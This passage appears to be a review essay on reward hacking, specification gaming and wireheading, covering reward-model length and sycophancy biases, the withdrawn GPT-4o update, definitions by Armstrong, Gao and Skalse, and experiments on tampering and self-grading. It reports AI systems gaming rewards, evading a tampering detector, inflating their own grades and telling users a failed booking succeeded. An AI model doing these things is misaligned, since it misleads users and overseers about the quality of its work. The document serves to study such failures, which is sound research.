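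The effect shows up when the data are split by length. Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. It picked the preferred answer 81% of the time when that answer was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. For a reward model based on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 81% and 48%, the second slightly worse than chance. Overall accuracy hides much of this gap because the preferred answer is more often the longer one, so a reward model that relies on length is usually right.

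Training a language model against a grader that favours longer answers makes the model's answers longer. Zhao and colleagues used the ordinary Qwen reward model and a version corrected for length to choose the better answer in each of 8,000 pairs. For each reward model, they then trained a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answers more probable. The resulting answers averaged 254 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the ordinary reward model and 174 with the corrected one.

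The extra 80 tokens did not improve the answers, as judged by GPT-4. It preferred the wordier model's answers to the starting model's in 62% of comparisons, compared with 67% for the model trained with the corrected grader. This is fairly strong evidence of padding, because language-model judges tend to favour longer answers.

Reinforcement learning can compound the effect over many rounds. When longer answers tend to score above the baseline, the update makes them more likely, so the next batch contains more of them. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which answers grew steadily longer during training and length accounted for much of the apparent improvement.

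*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), however, cites evidence that scores also rise when the added words carry information, so part of the link between length and reward reflects quality. Zhao and colleagues found that scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly, so padding raised the scores of very short answers much more than those of long ones.

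Newer reward models can have the opposite fault. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on grade-school maths problems, using a wrong answer, a correct answer of ordinary length and a wordier version of the same correct answer. The ordinary correct answers averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477. A reward model without a length bias would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often at either length.

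The oldest of the five models, built on a network called DeBERTa, performed at chance on answers of ordinary length but favoured the correct answer at a high rate when it was wordy. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was wordy, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above it. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. A language model trained against such a grader could score higher by being too brief. The exploitable behaviour depends on the grader, though the general mechanism is the same.

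Padding and sycophancy may also be linked inside the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a 2026 finding by Beigi and colleagues that the two exploits occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representations. Training a language model to use one exploit also increased its use of the other. This gives researchers a practical reason to study the two together, whatever they call them.

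### How training amplifies sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. For prompts that signal such a belief, they divided the possible answers into those that endorse it and those that correct it.

Bias enters the reward model when raters compare an endorsing answer with a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues convert the share of raters who prefer the endorsement into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and average them over all such pairs. When the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, endorsements receive a higher average reward than corrections if and only if the average log-odds are positive.

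The learned reward can favour correction on average even when raters prefer agreement in most cases. For example, suppose raters compare ten endorsing answers with the same correction. They prefer nine of the answers to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which endorses something dangerous, only 1% of the time. The learned reward for endorsement minus the reward for correction is then about +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, which averages −0.09.

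The next step is optimisation. In the idealised version of training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the trained model gives an answer a probability proportional to

π_base(*y* | *x*) × exp(β r(*x*, *y*)),

where π_base is the model before this training, r is the learned reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards reward. Take a model that endorses a false belief 30% of the time, and suppose every endorsement scores one point more than every correction. With β = 1, endorsements rise to 54%, and with β = 2 they rise to 76%. If corrections score one point more, the same training reduces endorsements to 14% and then 5%.

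The effect also depends on the starting model. If it endorses the belief only once in 1,000 answers, training with β = 1 and a one-point advantage raises the rate to only about three in 1,000. The rate rises most when the model already produces both kinds of answer. Under strong optimisation, endorsements can become more common even if they score lower on average, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few with exceptionally high scores.

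Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as a wrong answer offered with some doubt. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers endorsing the suggestion and 64 correcting it, then scored them with the reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

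They then tested whether this difference predicted the effect of optimisation. They used best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers, sycophancy increased on prompts where endorsement earned a higher reward and decreased on the others. These opposite results are good evidence for the mechanism, because if optimisation generally made models more agreeable, sycophancy would have increased on both sets of prompts. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting version, but that comparison is less informative about the cause.

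Fein and colleagues found that the problem persists in stronger reward models. They kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, then added a wrong suggestion. The five models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. One of the newer models favoured the user's answer 99.6% of the time when it was right and 58% of the time when it was wrong.

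Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activity. The same kind of correction worked poorly for sycophancy because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward only when an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, a one-point penalty would return endorsements to 30%. But this method requires a reliable detector of such endorsements, and a language model trained against an imperfect detector might learn to exploit its errors as well.

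Zhao and colleagues define "reward hacking" as exploiting flaws in a trained reward model. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, however, sycophancy can increase even when the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences perfectly, so they describe it as a feature of those preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. Whether sycophancy then counts as reward hacking depends on whether the intended reward is what raters approve of or what the designers hoped they would approve of.

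### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, had given too much weight to short-term preference signals.

OpenAI's explanation fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues. If a signal favours agreement, giving it more weight widens the score advantage of agreeable answers, and training makes those answers more common. Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, as happens when users rate replies to their own messages. OpenAI's explanation is not a controlled experiment either, which would have to compare training runs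 that differ only in the weight given to the signal.

According to OpenAI, the company changed the reward process and the model learned from the result. By that account, the episode is specification gaming in the narrow vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues cite OpenAI's follow-up post about it in their discussion of reward hacking. Calling it feedback tampering would require evidence that GPT-4o's replies had changed what users later approved of, but OpenAI's explanation concerns how heavily the company weighted users' approval.

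## The case for keeping the terms narrow

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. On this account, the clicks were genuine but a poor guide to what OpenAI wanted. In response, the company changed what it rewarded and, after the rollback, started adding tests for sycophancy to its pre-launch checks.

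If the model had been able to edit the log of clicks, it could have overwritten any better signals the engineers chose, so they would also have had to take away its access to the log. For this reason, researchers who keep "wireheading" and "reward tampering" narrow argue that interfering with a measurement is a separate failure from satisfying a bad measure and needs a separate remedy.

The difference also affects how to read experiments. The 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* groups a study of specification gaming and a study of reward tampering under "reward hacking", but cautions that they concern "related but distinct phenomena". A high rate of specification gaming in one experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often models would rewrite their own reward.

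### Armstrong's barometers

Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* starts with an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure. The AI could rewrite its internal reward counter, or alter the wire that feeds the counter. It could threaten the people who decide what to put on the wire. It could also seize the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each one and pump in extra air. Armstrong counts all five as clear cases of wireheading. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would also raise the pressure. He does not consider this a central case, even though it would be a bad result for anyone who wanted better weather.

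His definition explains the difference. The designers have a goal, which they may never have stated, and a "narrow measurement channel" is meant to measure progress towards it. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates the channel so that the channel no longer measures that progress. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing being measured. The air inside a few thousand domes is tiny compared with the atmosphere, whereas the carbon dioxide changes the atmosphere itself.

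This is broader than setting one's own reward signal directly, because it also covers sensors and people. In a comment on the post, Everitt rephrased it in his own terms as "tampering with goal measurement", which is close to reward tampering.

Armstrong asks whether some feature of the situation can usefully be described as a narrow measurement channel. This takes judgement, because he does not specify the channel in advance. Other definitions, including some of his own, use a causal diagram and label one particular violation of it as wireheading. Armstrong does not usually count teaching to the test as wireheading, even though it pursues a measure at the expense of its purpose, because teachers would drill skills and have students memorise facts anyway.

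Armstrong also thinks the circling boat in CoastRunners is probably not wireheading, since going round and hitting targets is most of what that game involves. He would find the label more natural for an agent that ran up its score by going in circles in SimCity, a city-building game whose score is meant to reflect tax revenue, population and amenities. Under Everitt's definition, the SimCity agent's behaviour would instead be gaming, because the agent would have left the scoring code and its inputs alone.

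### Gao's four categories

In 2022 the AI researcher Leo Gao published *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, which lists four things people call "wireheading" and keeps the word for only one of them. Gao does not discuss the weather-controlling AI, but his definitions suggest how to classify Armstrong's cases.

| Gao's category | What the agent does | Gao's examples | Armstrong's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
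| Specification gaming, or reward hacking | Arranges the world so that the reward function gives a high value in a way its creators did not intend | None | Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide |
| Reward-function input tampering | Makes the reward function see what it would see in a desirable world | Sensor tampering, virtual reality | Rigging the barometers, building small domes |
| Reward-function tampering | Changes the reward function | Meditation, a gridworld | Threatening the people who decide the reward, if they count as the reward function |
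| Wireheading | Changes the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm | Drugs that act like dopamine, setting the reward register | Rewriting the counter, altering the wire |

Gao describes specification gaming as "caring about the real world in the wrong way" and the other three as various ways of "not caring about the real world". One way to make this precise is to ask what the reward still depends on. The AI that uses carbon dioxide gets no reward until it has changed the atmosphere, and its reward would fall if the gas escaped. An AI that has fixed its counter at the maximum gets the same reward whatever happens to the atmosphere. Similarly, a summariser that pads its summaries still needs a high score from the reward model, but one that can edit the score file can get a high score with a blank page.

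Gao notes in a footnote that the reward function is not necessarily the policy's own goal, so the word "caring" shouldn't be read as a claim about what a trained network wants. The contrast is also not a ranking of failures by harm, since filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide could do far more damage than rewriting a counter.

The contrast is also weaker for examples in the middle of the list. In Everitt and colleagues' gridworld with fake diamonds, the agent covers its view with fakes but still has to walk to the goal area to collect the reward, so its reward depends partly on where it is.

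Gao's list helps determine which failures a system can have. Specification gaming can happen even when the agent is completely separate from the machinery that computes its reward. Input tampering is possible when the reward function can't observe everything that matters. The last two categories require what Gao calls an embedded setting, where the agent is part of the same world as its reward machinery.

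### Why the remedies differ

As in the summariser example, a better reward model doesn't protect a score that the agent can edit. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* gives a more general reason why accurate rewards may not be enough. It analyses an idealised agent that must infer its goal from what it observes. If people send a large reward whenever the world is as they want it, the agent could conclude that its goal is to bring about that state of the world, or that its goal is to have the reward sent. No observation can refute the second conclusion, which gives the agent a reason to take over the sending. More accurate rewards don't help, because they fit both conclusions. The argument concerns an ideal reasoner, though, and does not establish that trained networks reach the second conclusion.

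*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studied tampering in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to collect apples, and the distance between two movable blocks stored its feedback, so it could change the feedback by pushing or throwing a block. With standard reinforcement learning, the agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. An agent that learned from the true rewards, which the blocks could not affect, earned an average of 14.8.

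To improve the reward, the researchers subtracted a penalty whenever a trained detector suspected tampering, and they ended the episode if the detector was more than 50% sure. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector. The penalty clearly did not solve the problem, though the rise in tampering from 78% to 84% means little because results for the standard agents varied by about 20 percentage points between training runs.

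Decoupled approval, a proposed remedy for reward tampering, separates the action that receives feedback from the action the agent performs. The algorithm picks two actions independently from the current policy. The agent performs one, and a supervisor rates the other for its overall merit, which makes only the rated action more or less probable.

Suppose the correct rating is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to the next rating. Ordinary training on ratings would then use 1 for working and 10 for tampering. Under decoupled approval, if the agent tampers half the time, working receives an average rating of 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering an average of 0 + 5 = 5. Working's average stays one point higher however often the agent tampers. In the update rule, the corruption *c* contributes E[*c*] × E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)], where *k* is the rated action. This product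 is zero because its second factor is always zero.

With this method the agent tampered in 6% of episodes, the same rate as the agent trained on true rewards, and earned 13.7. Decoupling accounts for only part of the improvement, since an agent that learned from the same kind of rating, but for the action it actually performed, tampered in 18% of episodes. The proof also assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption excludes many realistic forms of corruption.

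Decoupled approval does not correct a supervisor who approves of the wrong things. Uesato and colleagues assume in their theory that the supervisor's approval is accurate, and in their experiment they generated the ratings with a network trained on the true rewards. Under this method, a supervisor who liked flattery would still teach the agent to flatter. Locking the score file has the same limit, because a secure reward channel would still carry the rater bias that Shapira and colleagues analysed.

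Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction when they say their solutions leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function. They also needed different solutions for different kinds of tampering. Having an agent judge its plans by its current reward function does not protect against false inputs. To address false inputs, they consider a reward that depends on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, or on its beliefs about the world. A history-based reward could penalise an agent for blocking its camera, but it couldn't stop the agent from replacing the reward function, because the original function no longer applies once it has been replaced.

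This could be a reason to divide tampering further, but one commenter on Gao's list would group his last three categories together, because an agent that judges plans by its current values and a model of the world would reject plans of all three kinds. Another commenter replied that those current values might themselves favour tampering.

Studies of coding agents give the argument from remedies some practical support. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that making test files read-only prevented models from editing the tests, but not from writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the answer it expects. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) found that locking the evaluation code blocked tampering but still let a scripted attacker train on the test data. Blocking access to the data prevented that training but not the tampering. The paper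 describes the two as "independent failure modes".

These results support the claim that a fix for one failure may leave the other untouched. They give less support to the stronger claim that isolation is the fix for tampering and better specification is the fix for everything else. Atinafu and Cohen stopped both failures by restricting access. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating of every kind, though models then did worse on legitimate tasks.

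### When a model's own grade becomes its reward

In a November 2025 paper that combines a short proof with an experiment, Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking but explicitly argue that the solutions "differ fundamentally". Most of the reward hacking seen so far calls for objectives that better capture the task, whereas wireheading calls for systems in which agents do not control their reward signals. Africa works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

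The proof concerns an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. A task-focused action affects the reward function's observations only through its effects on the world, whereas a wireheading action affects them directly. Africa and Ting assume that the wireheading action is always available and always earns an expected reward of 1, while no task-focused action can earn more than some amount *r* less than 1. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

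An agent that wireheads at every step receives

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is the most any agent can get. An agent that does one step of honest work and then behaves as well as possible receives at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). Subtracting the second from the first leaves at least 1 − *r*, which is greater than zero, so wireheading is always better for the agent. With γ = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, for example, the totals are 10 and at most 9.8.

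The proof's conclusion depends largely on its assumptions. If a monitor caught some of the manipulation and withheld the reward, so that wireheading received only 0.7 on average, honest work would receive more, at 0.8. The proof also describes the best policy for collecting reward, which training may not find.

In the experiment, a language model wrote an answer and then gave itself a grade between 0 and 1. Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. Each run trained the model with REINFORCE for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples.

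There were three conditions. The table gives approximate results for summarisation, where the effect was largest. The reward and accuracy figures are for Llama, and grade inflation is the average self-grade minus the average accuracy.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward | Result on summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score | Reward and accuracy both 0.20 |
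| Honest | Yes | The external score | Grade inflation of 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | Reward 0.95, accuracy 0.05, grade inflation of 0.92 |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade controlled the reward, so comparing them gives good evidence that control over the reward increased the inflation. That control accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation. The remaining 0.55 appeared even when the grade didn't affect the reward, so it can't be a response to the incentive.

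Some of that 0.55 may come from using ROUGE as the measure. A good summary can score low on ROUGE because it uses different words from the reference, so a self-grade well above the ROUGE score is not necessarily too high. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was close to zero or negative in the Honest condition, but it was about 0.20 on film reviews in the Selfgrade condition. Africa and Ting suggest that the guaranteed reward from a high grade is more attractive when a task is ambiguous.

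Models that wireheaded did not always abandon the task. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama mostly did, but Mistral still answered 75% of the arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting warn that larger models might resist the incentive or exploit it more subtly. A model might inflate its grades to gain people's trust or influence a decision to deploy it, even when the grades had no effect on its reward.

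### Did the model tamper with anything?

In the Selfgrade condition, Africa and Ting had the model output a grade and connected that grade to the reward. Models that gave a grade of 1 were therefore using the system as built, not breaking into the reward process.

An earlier post, *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019), explains why behaviour alone can't settle such cases. A tester presses a button if an AI seems to be behaving well, and the button determines the AI's reward. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like wireheading, but suppose the tester is a meddlesome government inspector and the researchers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave. The AI has then done what the researchers wanted. Its software and behaviour are the same in both versions, but only the first is wireheading.

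The narrow definitions classify the self-grading models' behavior differently. The models set their own reward signal directly, which is wireheading in the narrow sense. Under Armstrong's definition, this is wireheading if the grade was supposed to measure the answer's quality. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, it is tampering only if the models broke a condition the designers were relying on. A company that asked for honest grades and trained on them would be relying on honesty, so an inflated grade would break that condition. Africa and Ting predicted the inflation and built the experiment to produce it, so "tampering" is a strained description of what their models did.

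The experiment therefore supports the claim that when a model controls its reward, training can raise the reward while its work gets worse. It is much weaker evidence that a model would seek out a reward channel nobody had given it.

Africa and Ting's study also complicates the argument from remedies, because in their system the same change remedies both wireheading and specification gaming. They reduced the inflation by taking the grade out of the reward and using an external score instead. This removes the model's control over its reward, as their account of wireheading recommends, and it replaces a bad reward function with a better one, which is the usual remedy for specification gaming.

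### The growing domes

Another objection is that the boundary is too vague to be useful. *Defining AI wireheading* gives the best example. A small dome around a barometer is clearly wireheading, while a dome around the whole planet, pumped full of extra air, clearly isn't, because it actually raises atmospheric pressure. If the small domes grow and merge, the first case gradually becomes the second. Armstrong accepts that some cases must be ambiguous. He wanted a definition with clear examples on each side and never expected a perfectly sharp line.

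One reader of the post argued that the smooth transition is misleading, because no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. An AI whose goal is high barometer readings will build small domes, and an AI whose goal is a high-pressure atmosphere will build a single enormous dome. This objection holds for some goals, but others would produce intermediate cases. An AI that was supposed to give people better weather might put a dome over each city, where most of the people and perhaps most of the barometers are.

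A more convincing reply is that engineers can still act on the clear cases. They can know that an agent shouldn't be able to rewrite its counter without knowing the exact size at which a dome stops being wireheading. For the domes, though, the choice of remedy is also unclear. Placing barometers in many more locations would both make the channel harder to manipulate and measure the atmosphere better.

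"Tampering" is vague mostly when it is applied to sensors and people. Engineers can usually check whether an agent has permission to write to its score file or reward code. Limiting the term to those cases would make its boundary much sharper, but it would exclude rigged barometers and threatened raters, which Armstrong considered just as clear.

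## The case for one broad category

One reason to prefer a single category is that rigged barometers and threatened raters are hard to classify. On this view, flattery, padding and score-editing belong together because each raises a proxy, the measure that stands in for the designers' goal, at the expense of the goal itself. Amodei and colleagues had already defined reward hacking about this broadly in 2016.

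The training rule gives some support to this view because it uses only the score. It reinforces misleading a rater and overwriting a file equally if both earn the same score.

A measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. For example, a university that wants to look selective can improve its ratings by rejecting its best-qualified applicants. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that researchers often interpret reward hacking as an instance of this law. Even *Defining AI wireheading*, which tries to separate wireheading from other failures, accepts that every case of wireheading is also a case of Goodhart's law. One commenter on that post asked why anyone should bother with the distinction, since the solution is always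 a reward function that matches the real goal.

### A definition without a reward channel

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the broad view a mathematical form. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the true reward function, and J₂(π) what it earns under the proxy. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

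J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If training moves a system from π′ to π, its proxy reward goes up and its true reward goes down. A tie under either function doesn't count as a reversal.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Proxy A rewards the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and proxy B rewards it only for cleaning the attic. The last row of the table adds a robot that doesn't clean on some days.

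| What the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Everything on five days out of six, nothing on the sixth (daily average) | 2.5 | 1.67 | 0.83 |

Proxy B is hackable because it ranks the first row above the second, while the owner ranks them the other way. Proxy A is safe as long as the robot follows one of the eight fixed plans for which rooms to clean. The kitchen is worth no more than either of the rooms that proxy A counts, so ignoring it can produce ties but not reversals.

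Proxy A stops being safe once the robot can choose at random between plans. Under Proxy A, the third row scores higher than the fourth (2 versus 1.67), but the owner prefers the fourth (2.5 versus 2).

The same method produces a reversal for almost any proxy. It mixes the best plan, cleaning everything, with the worst, cleaning nothing, in different proportions. Under the true reward, cleaning only the attic and bedroom is worth as much as cleaning everything two-thirds of the time and nothing otherwise. Under proxy A, it is worth as much as always cleaning everything. Any mix between those two, such as cleaning everything five-sixths of the time, is better than cleaning the two rooms under the true reward but worse under the proxy. The two functions avoid a reversal only if every policy matches the same mix under both, in which case they rank all policies identically.

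Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically, as a reward and its double do. This remains true when considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. If the system is restricted to a finite list of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this last result needs one more condition, which rules out an unusual case where all the policies' behaviour varies along a single line.

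The definition refers to two reward functions, an environment and a set of policies. It does not include a reward channel, so how the proxy reward came to be high makes no difference. In the summariser example, average work has a quality of 5 and a score of 5. Flattery changes these to 4 and 8, and editing the score file changes them to 1 and 10, so both rank above average work on score and below it on quality. Padding raises the score to 7 but leaves quality at 5, so it ties with average work on quality. However, it ranks above a summariser that writes well half the time and averagely the other half on score, and below it on quality, because that summariser would get 6 on both. All three exploits therefore show that the score and the true quality are a hackable pair.

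Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the boundary between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise". They argue that a reward function could in principle prohibit every form of tampering if the state it evaluates includes the effects of tampering. For example, it could deduct points whenever someone has altered the score file. Leaving out that deduction would then be an omission like leaving out the kitchen. But the deduction has to reach the learning algorithm through the same file, which the agent can edit again.

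If the definition doesn't specify a channel, the category can also extend beyond training. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as the proxy and the user's unstated intentions as the true reward. When an agent follows the prompt to the letter but violates those intentions, the paper calls this reward hacking, "identical in structure" to the version that arises in training. The structural comparison is reasonable, but a prompt is not a reward, and the agent may never have been rewarded for reading prompts so literally.

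### When the grader is a person

Engineers can remove an agent's access to a file, but they can't stop a personal assistant from influencing its user, because it has to communicate with the user to be useful. If the user also rates the assistant, then the assistant is influencing part of its own reward process.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a DeepMind platform for simulating agents whose actions can affect their own feedback. Uesato and colleagues ran their apple-collecting experiment on it. The paper's running example is an assistant that learns from how satisfied its user says they are. The assistant could raise its ratings by encouraging a dependence on addictive games, which would make the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. Kumar and colleagues count this as tampering even though the assistant doesn't touch any code or stored score.

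In simplified form, the assistant in their model receives *c*(*S*, *D*). Here *D* is the feedback the user would give by their own standards before any manipulation, *S* is the state of the world, including the user's state of mind, and *c* describes how *S* distorts *D*. In REALab, the two blocks that store the feedback represent the user. If the agent moves one block, it distorts a single reading, which represents a momentary distortion of what the user reports. If it moves the other, it distorts all later readings as well, which represents a lasting change in the user's preferences.

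This comes close to making ordinary flattery a form of tampering, since a compliment can briefly make a rater more generous. But Kumar and colleagues also distinguish insecure feedback, which the agent can corrupt, from inaccurate feedback, which was a poor guide to the designers' wishes from the start. They associate inaccurate feedback with reward gaming and leave it aside. A rater who has always preferred flattery gives inaccurate feedback regardless of what the assistant does.

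Cases 3 and 4 of the summariser example differ in the same way. The flattery in case 3 exploits a bias in a frozen reward model, while the remarks in case 4 change what raters approve of. A company could test for such a change by showing the later summaries to similar raters who had never read the earlier ones. If the new raters gave them a 5 and the original raters gave them a 9, the summariser probably shifted the original raters' standards.

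However, a frozen reward model may not stay frozen for long. Kumar and colleagues point out that learning only from data collected in advance removes most or all opportunities to tamper, but they expect real systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting. If a company retrains its reward model every month on ratings from existing customers, flattery exploits a fixed bias within any one month, but over a year it may also change the customers' standards. This is probably the best argument against a sharp boundary at the human rater, because the same compliments can both exploit a rater's bias and change the rater's standards.

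Researchers disagree about whether influencing a person is tampering. Kaddour and colleagues count influencing the users who train a reward model as tampering, but don't say what kind of influence they mean. Taken literally, that would cover an assistant that introduces someone to a composer they come to love, since this changes what the person later approves of. Kumar and colleagues avoid that result by comparing the user's ratings with "idealized" preferences, but someone still has to decide which influences an ideal user would accept. In the simulation, researchers can compare the value written to the blocks with the value the agent reads, but they have no such record of what a person would have preferred without the assistant.

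Everitt and colleagues' definition gives a workable answer, though it depends on what the designers expected, as it did in the gridworld. Influencing a rater is tampering if the designers were relying on the rater's standards to stay free of that influence. Case 4 is therefore tampering if the company was counting on raters to judge summaries independently. Case 3 isn't, because the summariser doesn't change anyone's standards or the reward model trained on them.

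### What models have learned from live users

Companies now train models on the reactions of real users, so case 4 could in principle happen outside a simulation, but the published results mostly show case 3.

The clearest examples come from Meta, whose chatbot lets users mark a reply with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million past examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users. The version with the most weight received 28% more hearts than the version with none. Hearts are rare, so this amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 replies. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

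That version also said goodbye too often. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye on every turn. This is a case 3 exploit, although it relies on users' habits more than their vanity. The reward model had learned from past reactions and stayed fixed while the language model trained, so the farewells could not have changed what it rewarded. Han and colleagues had made sure that length had little effect on the reward model's scores, and replies stayed about as long as before, but the model still found an exploit other than padding.

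The sycophantic GPT-4o update also fits case 3, on OpenAI's account. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. With more time, users' standards might have shifted, but OpenAI reported no evidence that they had, and it began withdrawing the update within days.

A third example comes from the company behind the code editor Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes retraining the company's coding model, Composer, on users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Case 4 could develop in such a loop, but the reported exploits did not involve users' standards. The company originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer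 therefore learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written.

Composer exploited the filter on the training data in the first case and the reward formula in the second, but altered neither, so both cases count as specification gaming in the narrow vocabulary. They still support the broad view, because one training process produced exploits at different points in the reward process. Jackson and colleagues write that "each seam in the stack" becomes something the model can learn to exploit. They also argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the work, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. Meta's hearts and OpenAI's thumbs-up clicks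 did not meet that condition.

Even the closest evidence for case 4 comes from simulated users. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots in four settings. In two of them, therapy and politics, the conversation ended after a single reply, so the chatbots had no later rating to influence. They learned to encourage drug use or endorse extreme opinions because the simulated users already rewarded this, as in case 3. In the third setting, they learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. Only the fourth, where users were unsure about taking a harmful step, came close to case 4. Williams and colleagues nevertheless suggest that all such behaviour can be seen as an expression of "feedback tampering".

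### Why one definition may not be enough

Researchers who prefer narrow terms reply that failures with a shared definition can still have different causes, warning signs and remedies. This reply is consistent with everything Skalse and colleagues proved.

Two problems can have the same formal structure without having the same solution, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows mathematically. The paper studies agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment and defines exploitation of that model with the same pair of inequalities that Skalse and colleagues use for rewards. But the conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable proxy reward for a finite list of policies do not guarantee an equivalent safe world model.

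An engineer also learns little about a particular system from the label "hackable", because almost every imperfect proxy qualifies. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and caution that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The definition also counts reversals that are too unlikely to worry about, such as a robot that is learning to wash dishes but instead solves climate change and gets a low score for it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that knowing a pair of reward functions is hackable does not reveal whether the trained policy will be beneficial or harmful.

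*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, from a 2024 paper by Laidlaw and colleagues. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference is the average summariser, with a quality of 5. If padding earned the highest score available, the proxy would not be hackable, because quality would stay at 5. If the summariser could also edit the score file, the policy with the highest score would have a quality of 1, and the same reward model would become hackable. This definition doesn't mention a reward channel either, but a system's access to one can determine whether a proxy counts as hackable.

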